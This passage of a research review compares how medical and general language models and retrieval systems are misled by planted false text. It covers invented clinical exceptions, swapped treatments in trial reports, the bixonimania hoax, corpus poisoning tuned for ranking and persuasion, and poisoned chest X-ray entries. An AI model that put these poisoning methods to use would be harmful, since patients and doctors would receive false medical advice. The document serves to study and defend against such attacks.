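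Size could also explain some of the medical models' disadvantage. Science-Based Medicine reports that larger models generally resisted false statements better. Developers often build medical models from fairly small open ones. If the medical models in this study were mostly small, comparing them with GPT-4o would mix the effects of medical training and size. The reports don't contain enough detail to separate the two.

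Larger models don't do better in every kind of test. When Mo and colleagues swapped in invented and absurd treatments, Llama 3.1 was about as insensitive to the change with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. The commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash weren't clearly better. Mo and colleagues asked models what a set of trials had found, while Omar and colleagues asked models to look for errors. Larger models may be better at finding a mistake when asked to look for one, without being more likely to question a source unprompted, which is what RAG systems usually need them to do.

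### How much do the rankings depend on the test?

The same model's misled rate can differ widely between tests. Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of about 37% for GPT-5.4 with one false sentence on the three MedMisBench question sets that Linzmayer and Elhadad reused. Linzmayer and Elhadad got 19.3% with the same false sentences and the same level of reasoning effort but a different prompt. They didn't investigate the cause of the difference, which is three times as large as the gap between MedGemma and Gemma 4 with one false sentence. A different prompt could therefore plausibly reverse the order of those two models.

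The results also vary between runs. Zhou and colleagues twice reported baseline results for the same 600 questions with the same false sentences. Qwen's misled rate was 61.3% in one run and 67.5% in the other, and Claude's was 35.0% and 39.0%. Random variation should be smaller over the full set of questions, but small gaps between models are still weak evidence of a real difference.

The contrast is even greater for gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. Its misled rate was 40.5% in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 500 questions from US National Institutes of Health websites, with a false claim from the user in the same message. When it had no reference answer to consult, it gave an incorrect answer that agreed with the claim only 1.6% of the time. The two studies used different measures, and models in the second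 study wrote free-text answers instead of choosing an option. The questions in the second study were probably easier too. gpt-oss-120b also scored every response in that study, including its own, although its scores agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

Ping and colleagues compared five open-weight general models and found that the question mattered more than the model. When the user's first message contained the false claim, the odds of failure were about 67 times as high for a question on which models gave in easily as for an average question, but only about 3 times as high for a model that gave in easily as for an average model. Five models are too few to estimate the variation between models well, but the difference between these ratios is large.

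MedGemma's misled rate covers about 5,400 questions and Gemma 4's covers about 7,500, so the two rates come from different sets of questions. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions both had answered correctly, and Zhou and colleagues' data should make that possible.

The misled rates in these studies aren't reliable estimates for current models, because the models tested are no longer new. The main general models in MedMisBench date from February to April 2026, and Omar and colleagues tested an older generation that included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Newer models may reason for longer, but that doesn't necessarily make them harder to mislead, because longer reasoning has an uneven effect.

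## Do models believe false text more readily when it reads like a guideline or a journal article?

On average, official wording makes a false medical claim only slightly more convincing to models than a flat statement with no source. The difference is much larger between impersonal statements, which models often accept, and claims attributed to a patient, which they mostly ignore. Only one medical model has been tested directly for this, and official wording didn't influence it noticeably more than it influenced general models.

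### Official sources, patients and no source at all

In MedMisBench, Zhou and colleagues added false sentences to medical questions and framed each sentence in one of three ways. Some stated the claim with no source. Others presented it as something the patient believed or insisted on. The rest attributed it to an official source, such as a guideline, a discharge note, a hospital protocol or a senior doctor.

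With one false sentence in the prompt, the misled rate across all 11 configurations averaged 65.2% for claims with no source, 18.5% for patients' claims and 69.5% for official claims. The table gives the percentages for each model, using the higher reasoning level for models tested at two levels.

| Model | No source | Patient's claim | Official source | Official minus no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
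| GPT-5.4 | 55.1 | 6.0 | 47.1 | −8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.2 | 12.1 | 49.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 14.0 | 78.8 | +11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | 13.9 | 94.1 | +9.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.1 | 23.2 | 80.6 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.1 | 43.3 | 77.3 | +3.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.4 | 38.0 | 80.9 | +5.5 |

Official framing had a four-point advantage on average, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. It made all of Google's models easier to mislead and GPT-5.4 and Claude harder to mislead. An attacker who wrote a plain statement without inventing a source would have done only slightly worse on average.

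The effect of a claim's source also varied with the reasoning level. Longer reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's misled rate for official claims from 54.1% to 47.1%, but its rate for claims with no source rose slightly, from 53.4% to 55.1%. Claude's rates moved in the same directions. Longer reasoning also raised Flash-Lite's misled rate, but only for impersonal statements, and its rate for patients' claims stayed at about 14%.

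Each framing went with different questions, so the questions themselves could have caused some of these differences. To check, Zhou and colleagues gave each of 600 questions the two framings it hadn't originally had, then ran three models on the new versions.

| Model | No source | Patient's claim | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 15.7 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
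| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.0 | 46.7 | 74.3 |

The gap between patients' claims and the other two framings remained after the swap. The effect of an official source barely changed. On the same questions, an official source raised these three models' misled rates by an average of about 0.3 points with the original framings and about one point after the swap. Both increases are too small to mean much with three models and 600 questions.

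A sentence reporting that a patient believes something can be true even when the belief is false, so a model can accept the sentence completely and still give the right answer. This is a simpler explanation than models distrusting patients. Testing trust in sources would require a doubtful source that asserts the claim outright, such as an anonymous web page, and MedMisBench doesn't include one.

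It also doesn't include journal articles among its official sources. When the prompt contains the full set of true and false sentences, they all have the same framing, so a guideline never appears alongside a weaker source. Under those conditions, official framing made almost no difference. The average misled rate was 23.6%, compared with 23.0% for claims with no source.

In the clinicians' review of 89 cases, Zhou and colleagues found that official claims had about 63% lower odds of the worst outcome than claims with no source, after adjusting for the model and the type of falsehood. The worst outcome was a wrong answer that relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. The sample is small, though.

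### Does the type of falsehood matter?

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the false sentences by what was wrong with them. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to give the standard treatment, had the highest misled rate, at 64.1%. Irrelevant anchors, details that seem to suggest a diagnosis but have no bearing on the case, had the lowest, at 20.9%. The researchers conclude that the most dangerous falsehoods are invented rules, thresholds or exceptions for clinical decisions.

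However, framing differs widely between types, so their effects are hard to separate. By Linzmayer and Elhadad's counts, 83% of the irrelevant anchors in the three question sets they reused are patients' claims, compared with 21% of the invented exceptions. The last column below shows the expected misled rate if only framing mattered, calculated from these counts and the average rate for each framing.

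| Type of falsehood | Misled rate | Share framed as patients' claims | Rate expected from framing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exception | 64.1% | 21% | 58% |
| Altered threshold | 60.9% | 24% | 56% |
| Reversed relationship or sequence | 53.4% | 29% | 53% |
| Misinterpreted clue | 50.4% | 29% | 53% |
| Irrelevant anchor | 20.9% | 83% | 27% |

Framing alone would produce about 31 of the 43 points in the observed gap between invented exceptions and irrelevant anchors. This probably overstates the effect of framing a little, because irrelevant anchors make up over a quarter of the patients' claims and may pull down the average for that framing. Still, most of the apparent weakness of irrelevant anchors seems to come from who is making the claim.

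The type of falsehood probably has an effect separate from framing. Invented exceptions and altered thresholds both misled models about five or six points more often than their framing predicts. In the clinicians' review, invented exceptions had 2.4 times the odds of the worst outcome compared with misinterpreted clues, after adjusting for framing, but only 16 of the reviewed cases involved an invented exception. Invented exceptions may be hard to reject because medicine has so many real ones, and a model may not have learned them all.

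### A bare assertion can work better than evidence

The three models that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested chose the false option 10 to 27 percentage points more often after an unsupported assertion than after invented evidence, although a careful reader should find the evidence more persuasive.

The result is similar if we count only the questions that each model had first answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B switched to the false option on 58.2% of these when shown invented evidence and on 66.6% when shown the bare assertion. The figures were 35.6% and 55.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and 16.6% and 43.5% for GPT-5.4.

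The claimed source mattered more for bare assertions than for evidence. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the false option rose by 71 points when a clinical guideline was given as the source of the assertion, 53 points when no source was given, and only 4 points when the source was a patient. Official framing added 18 points here compared with no source, whereas in MedMisBench it made GPT-5.4 harder to mislead. One possible reason is that a bare assertion has no medical content to check, so its source is the only basis for judging it.

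These results may not carry over to RAG systems, because the assertions named an option by its letter. No real guideline refers to exam options, so such an assertion looks more like a leaked answer key, and a model may reasonably treat it as one. An attacker who plants a passage usually doesn't know the options, and real questions from doctors don't come with any.

False sentences with no source were also harder to spot in the models' answers. For 1,153 questions with such sentences, Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second model, GPT-4.1, judge whether each final answer mentioned the false sentence. Its judgements agreed closely with a human reader's on a sample of 100.

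| Model | Final answers that didn't mention the invented evidence | Final answers that didn't mention the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

The scoring rules exaggerate this contrast. They counted an answer as mentioning the invented evidence if it repeated that evidence, even if the model presented it as its own knowledge, but they didn't count an answer that only agreed with the bare assertion. An answer scored as a mention could therefore give the user a confident medical statement with no hint that it came from the added text.

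When an answer didn't mention the invented evidence, the model had usually not acted on it. Only 2% to 15% of these answers had adopted the false option, compared with 61% to 88% of answers that didn't mention the bare assertion.

The models mentioned the false sentence far more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. The two models that expose their traces left it out of only 2% to 19% of them. Commercial systems often withhold the full trace, so a doctor using one would normally see just the final answer.

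### Hospital notes and social media posts

In Omar and colleagues' study in The Lancet Digital Health, models accepted about 46% of the invented recommendations in hospital discharge notes, compared with about 9% of the health myths from Reddit, across all the models tested. This is often taken as evidence that models trust clinical writing, but the two kinds of text also differ in ways other than style that could explain much of the gap.

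The Reddit myths were already circulating, so the models had probably seen many of them debunked during training. The researchers invented the recommendations in the discharge notes, so nobody had published a rebuttal. Each recommendation also sat inside a long and otherwise genuine note, where it would be harder to notice. Isolating the effect of style would require writing the same false claim as both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

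In a closer test of this, the study added an appeal to authority to the same false claims, and the acceptance rate rose from about 32% to about 35%. That rise of about three points is close to the four-point effect of official framing in MedMisBench and far smaller than the gap between discharge notes and Reddit.

### Trial reports about toasters and poisons

The closest thing to a test with journal articles is an experiment in which Mo and colleagues swapped false treatments into real trial reports. They tested nine models with an average of about two reports per question, mostly abstracts.

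The reports removed most signs of doubt from both the models' reasoning and their answers. Without the reports, the models' reasoning often showed some sign that an everyday object was out of place, in more than 80% of responses under some conditions, though usually the model just reinterpreted the object as a plausible treatment. With the reports, such signs were much rarer, and up to 80% of responses about poisons showed no awareness of a problem. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the responses, and its labels matched human labels 90% of the time on a sample of 70.

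Telling the models to act as experienced clinicians who write systematic reviews made no difference. Even when prompted to be sceptical, the four models whose probabilities the team examined typically gave their chosen answer a probability above 90%.

Mo and colleagues studied how this happens inside one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal representation of each word. They then applied it to the word "toaster" in trial reports where "toaster" had replaced the treatment's name. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled "toaster" as a treatment.

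As a control, the team inserted "toaster" into random sentences from other trial reports, and the word didn't fully shift. Scientific vocabulary alone therefore wasn't enough, and the full change seems to have required a coherent account in which the toaster acted as a treatment. This case study covers one word in one model, but it suggests that a consistent story makes a planted passage more effective than academic wording does.

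The experiment didn't include an informal version of the same trials, so it can't show that the journal format made the models believe them. A model might have accepted a blog post with the same numbers. Mo and colleagues cite Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that, on general questions, misinformation sways models more when it is written in an objective, formal style, such as a scientific reference.

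### The disease that didn't exist

In a Swedish hoax, false research papers reached the public through real products. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review.

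The papers contained obvious jokes, such as thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless described bixonimania as a real and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were replies to questions that did not name the disease.

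Smithsonian magazine doesn't report whether the chatbots found the texts by searching the web or had learned them in training. Searching is more likely for the early answers, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first paper on 26 April, which left very little time for either to enter a model's training data before the end of April. Later answers could have come from searching or training.

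The dates also weaken the case as evidence about academic style. Any chatbot that described the disease before 26 April must have relied on the blog posts or other informal text. The disease was also new, so the models had no earlier information about it that could contradict the false text, and they might have repeated that text whatever its format.

Omar nevertheless sees style as part of the problem. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, quotes Omar as telling Nature that hallucinations increase when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. The article gives no figures for this.

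Three researchers in India cited the hoax's fake work in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper in March 2026. The hoax therefore also matters for PubMed-based systems, because a planted claim can get into the peer-reviewed literature when other researchers cite it, even if its author never submits anything to a journal.

### Do medical models trust official text more?

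MedGemma is the only medical model with published results for each framing. Its misled rate was 5.5 points higher when claims were attributed to official sources than when they had no source. The increase was 7.5 points for Gemma 4 and 3.2 points for Qwen, the two general models of similar size. Since MedGemma's increase falls between theirs, these results don't suggest that medical training made it especially susceptible to claims attributed to official sources.

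MedGemma had a higher misled rate than Gemma 4 on patients' claims (38.0% compared with 23.2%). This gap is more likely to come from MedGemma's unstable answers than from it being worse at telling a patient's belief from a fact. About 19% of MedGemma's correct answers and 5% of Gemma 4's changed to options that the false sentence didn't support. If such changes were equally common under every framing, both models would have adopted the patient's claim about 19% of the time.

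The pattern is similar when the results are split by type of falsehood. Invented exceptions misled MedGemma most often, at 76.5%, but Qwen and Gemma 4 were close behind, at 74.8% and 73.2%. MedGemma differed most from Gemma 4 on irrelevant anchors, most of which are patients' claims. These misled MedGemma 38.2% of the time and Gemma 4 21.3%.

Mo and colleagues offer a few hints from a medical model and its base model. In one altered trial report, the word "hammer" replaced "ibuprofen", the name of a painkiller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", so it had apparently worked out the original treatment. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, the medical model built from it, recommended the hammer without comment. Both models concluded that the hammer relieved pain better than a placebo.

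The team suggests that training HuatuoGPT to reason at length made it rely more on the text it was given, and that medical fine-tuning may have weakened its everyday knowledge. The model had both kinds of training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The team printed only two such examples, and over the full set of questions HuatuoGPT reacted to the altered treatments about as weakly as its base model.

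Lim and colleagues found that a confident tone in a user's message influenced the medical model Med42, but the tone of a message is different from the format of a document. So the evidence shows that models in general accept impersonal medical claims too readily, but it doesn't show that medical models are more prone to this.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write the same false claim as a guideline, a journal abstract and an anonymous forum post, and give each version to a medical model and its base model. Meditron would be a good candidate because it was trained on research papers.

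## What happens when retrieval and answering are attacked together?

Most of the experiments described so far tested either retrieval or the reader model's response, but an attack has to succeed at both. Tests closer to a whole system suggest that the result depends heavily on what else the reader model receives. Even strong general models usually repeat a false document's claim when it is the only document in the prompt, and they do much better when most of the other passages clearly support the right answer. We have much less evidence on whether biomedical retrievers and medical language models help or hurt in a whole system.

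### A rough calculation

If the two steps are independent, the chance that a planted passage overturns a correct answer is the retrieval success rate multiplied by the misled rate. The table shows this product for two retrievers and two readers, using the average retrieval rates from Xian and colleagues and the misled rates that Zhang and colleagues measured in HealthContradict.

| | Meditron3-8B, medical (misled rate 0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B, general (misled rate 0.59) |
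|---|---|---|
| MedCPT, biomedical (retrieval rate 0.87) | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Contriever, general (retrieval rate 0.77) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The choice of reader matters more than the choice of retriever here. Replacing Llama with Meditron3-8B cuts the risk by 46%, while replacing MedCPT with Contriever cuts it by only 11%. The fully medical system has a lower risk (0.28) than the fully general one (0.45).

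That ranking depends on which pair of readers is used. In the other large pair from HealthContradict, the medical model lost at least 50% of its correct answers, and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost at least 34%. With those minimum rates, the calculation gives 0.44 for the fully medical system and 0.26 for the fully general one.

The retrieval rates and misled rates also come from very different tests. Retrieval was tested with short passages that copied the question, while the misled rates come from tests where a long web page was the only document in the prompt. Both reader models did much better when the prompt also included a correct page.

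Whether a planted passage is retrieved and whether it misleads the reader are also probably not independent. On an obscure topic, there may be few genuine passages to outrank it, and the reader's training may have covered little of the topic. Suppose the retrieval rate is 1.0 and the misled rate is 0.8 on half of all topics, and the rates are 0.6 and 0.2 on the other half. The average rates are 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40, but the true combined rate is 0.46.

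Finally, a reader with a low misled rate in the table could still do badly against another kind of attack. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight general-purpose models and found that success depended strongly on the model, with different attacks working best on different models.

### Measuring both steps in one system

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) measured retrieval and persuasion together on BioASQ questions. (Their attack is unrelated to the question benchmark of the same name.) In each of 1,000 trials, they planted one document, which they had written without seeing the test question. The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the reader, GPT-4o mini, were both general-purpose.

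The table shows the results when each planted document targeted a single fact. The third column appears to cover only questions for which the search returned the planted document, because Chen and colleagues treat that rate as undefined when the search never returns it. The last column is the product of the other two. It doesn't need the independence assumption, because both rates come from the same trials.

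| Documents given to the reader | Planted document retrieved | False answer, if retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

A longer list gave the planted document more chances to appear but also more genuine text to compete with, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The combined rate for the older PoisonedRAG attack also barely changed, staying between 39% and 40%. A developer therefore can't assume that a longer list will weaken the attack or that a shorter one will keep it out. If the gap between MedCPT and Contriever shrinks in longer lists, that doesn't necessarily make either system safer.

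Chen and colleagues also found direct evidence that the two conditions conflict. When they revised the planted documents for persuasiveness as well as ranking, the retrieval rate fell from 80.3% to 75.7%, but the rate of false answers after retrieval rose from 61.4% to 78.3%. The combined rate of retrieval and a false answer rose from 49% to 59%. An attacker would accept fewer retrievals to get more false answers overall, so a retriever's score against passages written only to rank high is a poor guide to its risk in use.

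The attack was much weaker when one document had to cover a whole source article instead of one fact. The search returned that document for 40.2% of questions, and the answering model gave a false answer to 46.8% of those, or about 19% of all questions. Another attack in the same test had its documents retrieved more often, for 48.9% of questions, but caused false answers to only about 7% of all questions.

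### False documents about health treatments

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, studied how different mixtures of true and false documents affect a reader's answers. They used 27 questions about general treatments from the 2021 round of TREC and 22 about COVID-19 from the 2020 round. TREC is the series of search-engine evaluations that also supplied the questions for HealthContradict. Assessors had labelled real web pages for each question as helpful or harmful. The team added false documents that other researchers had generated with language models, some by rewriting harmful pages, some by reversing the facts in helpful pages, and some from scratch.

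For most of the study, the team assumed the search had already returned the documents. They tested six general-purpose models and no medical ones. They used another model to grade whether each answer took the correct position on the treatment, and its grades agreed closely with a second model's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions from 2021, with at most one document in the prompt.

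| Reader | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | False document written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

Each figure in the first column rests on only 27 answers, so the differences between models there are unreliable. The drop in the last column, however, is far too large to be chance. A single false document, written for the question, eliminated almost all of these models' correct answers about the treatment.

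These results undermine the main conclusion of the rough calculation. The documents written from scratch cut every model's accuracy by at least 95% of its starting value. If we use that figure as the misled rate, replacing one reader with another changes the combined risk by only three or four percentage points, while replacing MedCPT with Contriever changes it by about ten. The choice of reader may matter more than the choice of retriever against ordinary misinformation, but less against text that an attacker has written for the purpose. A medical reader might resist these documents better than the six models tested, but Amirshahi and colleagues didn't include one.

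Accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker produced the text. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 34.5% with documents that reversed the facts in helpful pages, and 61% to 63% with documents that reworded harmful ones. Surprisingly, the reworded documents did less damage than the real harmful pages. The language model that reworded them may have softened the false claims, but the paper doesn't examine this.

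Models resisted false documents about COVID-19 better than those about other topics. On neutrally worded COVID-19 questions, GPT-4.1 was right 70.3% of the time after a harmful page and 19.2% after a document written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 misinformation when they trained these models. Without a document, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets of questions, so prior knowledge doesn't explain its better results on COVID-19. But the two sets use different documents, and the COVID-19 pages may have been less convincing.

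The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the 2021 questions correctly when the user leaned towards the true answer and 66.7% when the user leaned towards the false one. With a harmful page, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. A user who already believes the planted claim is therefore at more risk from it. When the document was written from scratch, accuracy was below 5% whichever way the user leaned.

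### True and false documents together

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that a helpful document can preserve a model's accuracy when a false one is also present, but their tests with pairs of documents support this only partly. They gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document and one false document written from scratch, with a question worded to lean towards the truth. The model answered correctly 39.1% of the time when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. Both figures are far above the 1.7% it scored with the false document alone, but less than half of the 92.5% it scored with no documents.

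The team found that the order of the two documents made little difference. GPT-4.1 did six to eight points better with the helpful page second in all three comparisons they describe in detail, but the margins of error overlap.

Another test used lists of ten passages with a fixed mix of true and false. When eight true passages came before two false ones, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly, and often all of them. When eight false passages came before two true ones, its accuracy on the 2021 questions fell to 26% if the false passages were made by reversing facts, and to about 4% if they were written from scratch. These percentages are close to multiples of 4.35% (1/23), which suggests that each is based on 23 questions, answered once each.

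The majority always came first in these lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of position. The results with pairs suggest that numbers matter more. The risk to a real system therefore depends on how many planted passages reach the list, which neither a retrieval success rate nor the calculation above takes into account.

A large majority of genuine passages may not be enough to protect a model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini repeated the planted claim 62.8% of the time even when the false document was one of 20. The other 19 may have been on the right subject without answering the question, whereas all eight true passages in Amirshahi and colleagues' lists came from pages that gave the correct answer. BioASQ questions are also about research findings that a small model is less likely to know. Genuine passages seem to protect the model mainly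 when they contradict the planted one.

In another test, the team split all the documents into overlapping 512-word passages and used MonoT5, a general-purpose re-ranker, to pick the best ten for each question. For the 2021 questions, about 94% of the chosen passages came from the generated false documents and only 5% from helpful pages. GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of neutral questions correctly, apparently 3 out of 23.

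The test included six generated false documents for every helpful page, and these false documents made up 77% of all documents before re-ranking. The re-ranker, MonoT5, did favour them, but most of the imbalance was already there. The test isn't a realistic picture of a poisoned corpus, because planted documents would be a tiny fraction of a corpus like PubMed.

Other evidence suggests that re-ranking can hinder an attacker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks were much weaker against systems that split documents into pieces and re-rank them. One likely reason for the difference is that splitting can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that carries the false claim. This doesn't happen with documents that argue for the false claim throughout, like those in Amirshahi and colleagues' test.

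### Planted chest X-ray reports

Some medical systems search for images instead of text. A doctor submits an X-ray, the retriever finds the most similar stored image, and the reader receives the report attached to that image. In work presented at the ACL 2026 conference, Yang and colleagues attacked systems of this kind by adding slightly altered images paired with false reports. These pairs made up less than 1% of the collection.

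Yang and colleagues' attack exploits the similarity between medical images. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from the same few angles, so their embeddings sit close together. This makes the attack harder in one way, since many genuine images lie near any X-ray that a doctor might submit. But the embeddings also fall into groups, and an image near the centre of a group is fairly close to every X-ray in it. The researchers found 40 groups and planted one image for each, without knowing what anyone would ask.

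On IU-XRay, a public set of chest X-rays, a system with no defences and a retriever called CLIP ranked a planted image first for about 33% of queries and in the top five for 76%. This is evidence that guessing the typical query can work, but not that medical images are unusually easy to attack, because the team didn't try the same method on everyday photographs. Their two-dimensional plots show the tight groups, but the plotting method tends to make groups look more separate than they are.

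The false reports contain small distortions, such as a change in how severe a finding is, because the team expects models to detect and correct blatant errors. Amirshahi and colleagues, however, found that outright false documents misled every model. The image may explain the difference. A model given an X-ray can check the report against the image, whereas a model answering a question about a treatment can check the documents only against what it learned in training.

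Yang and colleagues gave each reader only the top search result and tested one medical model, LLaVA-Med, against four general ones. The table shows scores on yes-or-no questions about two sets of chest X-rays. A score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, so LLaVA-Med's 28.0 means it answered 64% of the questions correctly. The "planted" columns include only the questions for which the search returned a planted entry.

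| Reader | IU-XRay: no retrieval | IU-XRay: clean | IU-XRay: planted | MIMIC-CXR: no retrieval | MIMIC-CXR: clean | MIMIC-CXR: planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.3 | 93.9 | 87.4 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 89.6 | 61.5 | 24.0 | 37.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.2 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 14.6 | 72.5 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 23.3 |

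LLaVA-Med, the medical model, lost 44 points on IU-XRay, while GPT-5 lost 6. This gap doesn't show that medical training made LLaVA-Med more vulnerable, because the model dates from 2023 and is much smaller than a leading commercial model, and the study didn't include LLaVA, its base model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model, lost about 61% of its clean score, the same share as LLaVA-Med. On IU-XRay, these two models did worst without retrieval, so they probably relied most on the retrieved report, whether it was true or false.

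The MIMIC-CXR results don't fit that explanation, because good prior knowledge didn't protect LLaVA-Med there. It had the best score of the five models without retrieval, and genuine reports didn't improve it, but planted reports cut its score from 65.9 to 23.3.

The clean and planted columns also cover different questions, and the planted entries may have been retrieved mostly for X-rays that were easier or harder than average. GPT-5 scored 97.8 on the IU-XRay questions where a rival attack's planted entry was retrieved, compared with a clean score of 93.9. Since a successful attack shouldn't make a model more accurate, this suggests that the difference in questions affects the scores.

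These figures can be used to check whether simple arithmetic can combine the two steps. If 33% of queries return a planted report, a reader's overall score should be 33% of its planted score plus 67% of its clean one. For GPT-5 this gives 91.8, and the measured score with CLIP was 92.0. For LLaVA-Med it gives 58.0, and the measured score was 65.3. The other three models fall within six points of their predictions. The clean scores are averages over two retrievers, so an exact match wasn't likely. The arithmetic seems good enough for a rough estimate when both rates come from the same system.

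All of Yang and colleagues' retrievers were general-purpose, so the study can't show whether a medical retriever would have let fewer planted images through.

### Medical and general readers in the same system

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, compared LLaVA-Med-1.5 with Qwen-VL, a general model, on the same two sets of X-rays. Their heaviest attack combined false images and false text at a poisoning level of 35%, far above the 1% in Yang and colleagues' work. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score that falls when a model misses positive cases or reports false ones.

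| Reader and image set | Accuracy, clean → attacked | F1, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU-XRay | 86.7 → 71.2 | 79.0 → 51.4 |
| Qwen-VL, IU-XRay | 82.9 → 66.3 | 72.5 → 57.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | 89.8 → 73.8 | 91.5 → 74.9 |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 86.0 → 68.7 | 86.0 → 68.2 |

The medical model's accuracy fell about one point less than that of the general model, Qwen-VL, on each dataset, which is too small a difference to mean much. But on IU-XRay, the medical model's F1 fell by almost 28 points, compared with 15 for Qwen-VL, and ended up lower than Qwen-VL's.

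Zuo and colleagues conclude that Qwen-VL was consistently the weaker model and attribute this to its lack of medical training. But in their table, Qwen-VL is not weaker on F1 for IU-XRay, and when they discuss that comparison they report LLaVA-Med's precision as its F1. They describe their retriever as trained on biomedical data in one place but name two general-purpose retrievers in another, so it isn't clear which kind they attacked.

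They also poisoned the retriever, the re-ranker and the reader separately to find the weakest part of the system, and concluded that it was the reader. But the differences are small. On IU-XRay, LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 74.4% with the retriever poisoned, 73.9% with the re-ranker and 72.4% with the reader.

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-matched comparison because it tested LLaVA-Med alongside its base model. The attack slightly alters the X-ray that the user submits so that the retriever returns reports of a disease the patient doesn't have. It plants nothing in the corpus, so the reports are genuine, but the answering model must still either rely on these misleading reports or discount them.

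The team used 100 normal chest X-rays and counted how often the system diagnosed pneumonia in one task and oedema (excess fluid) in another. They repeated this with three medical retrievers and five strengths of alteration. The table averages the success rates over both tasks and all five strengths.

| Medical retriever | With LLaVA-Med (medical reader) | With LLaVA (general reader) |
|---|---|---|
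| PMC-CLIP | 93% | 86% |
| BiomedCLIP | 64% | 59% |
| MONET | 48% | 45% |

The attack succeeded about five percentage points more often with the medical reader, which did worse in 25 of the 30 conditions. Those conditions are far from independent, because each task uses the same 100 images throughout. LLaVA-Med may rely on retrieved reports slightly more than LLaVA does, or it may just state diagnoses more clearly, which would make them easier for the judging model to count.

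The retriever made a much larger difference, around 40 points between the best and the worst. That reverses the order in the rough calculation. It also means MedCPT may be a poor guide to other medical retrievers.

PMC-CLIP's results call for some caution. On the pneumonia task with LLaVA-Med, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with the weakest alteration and 99% with the strongest. If the alteration alone caused these successes, a stronger one should have helped more. PMC-CLIP may have returned pneumonia reports for some normal X-rays even before they were altered, although Shang and colleagues say that the system classified all 100 unaltered images as normal.

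### Has anyone varied both parts?

No published study appears to have planted passages in a system while switching both the retriever and the reader between medical and general versions. Shang and colleagues switched only the reader. Yang and colleagues used only general-purpose retrievers. The studies by Amirshahi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used no medical retriever or reader.

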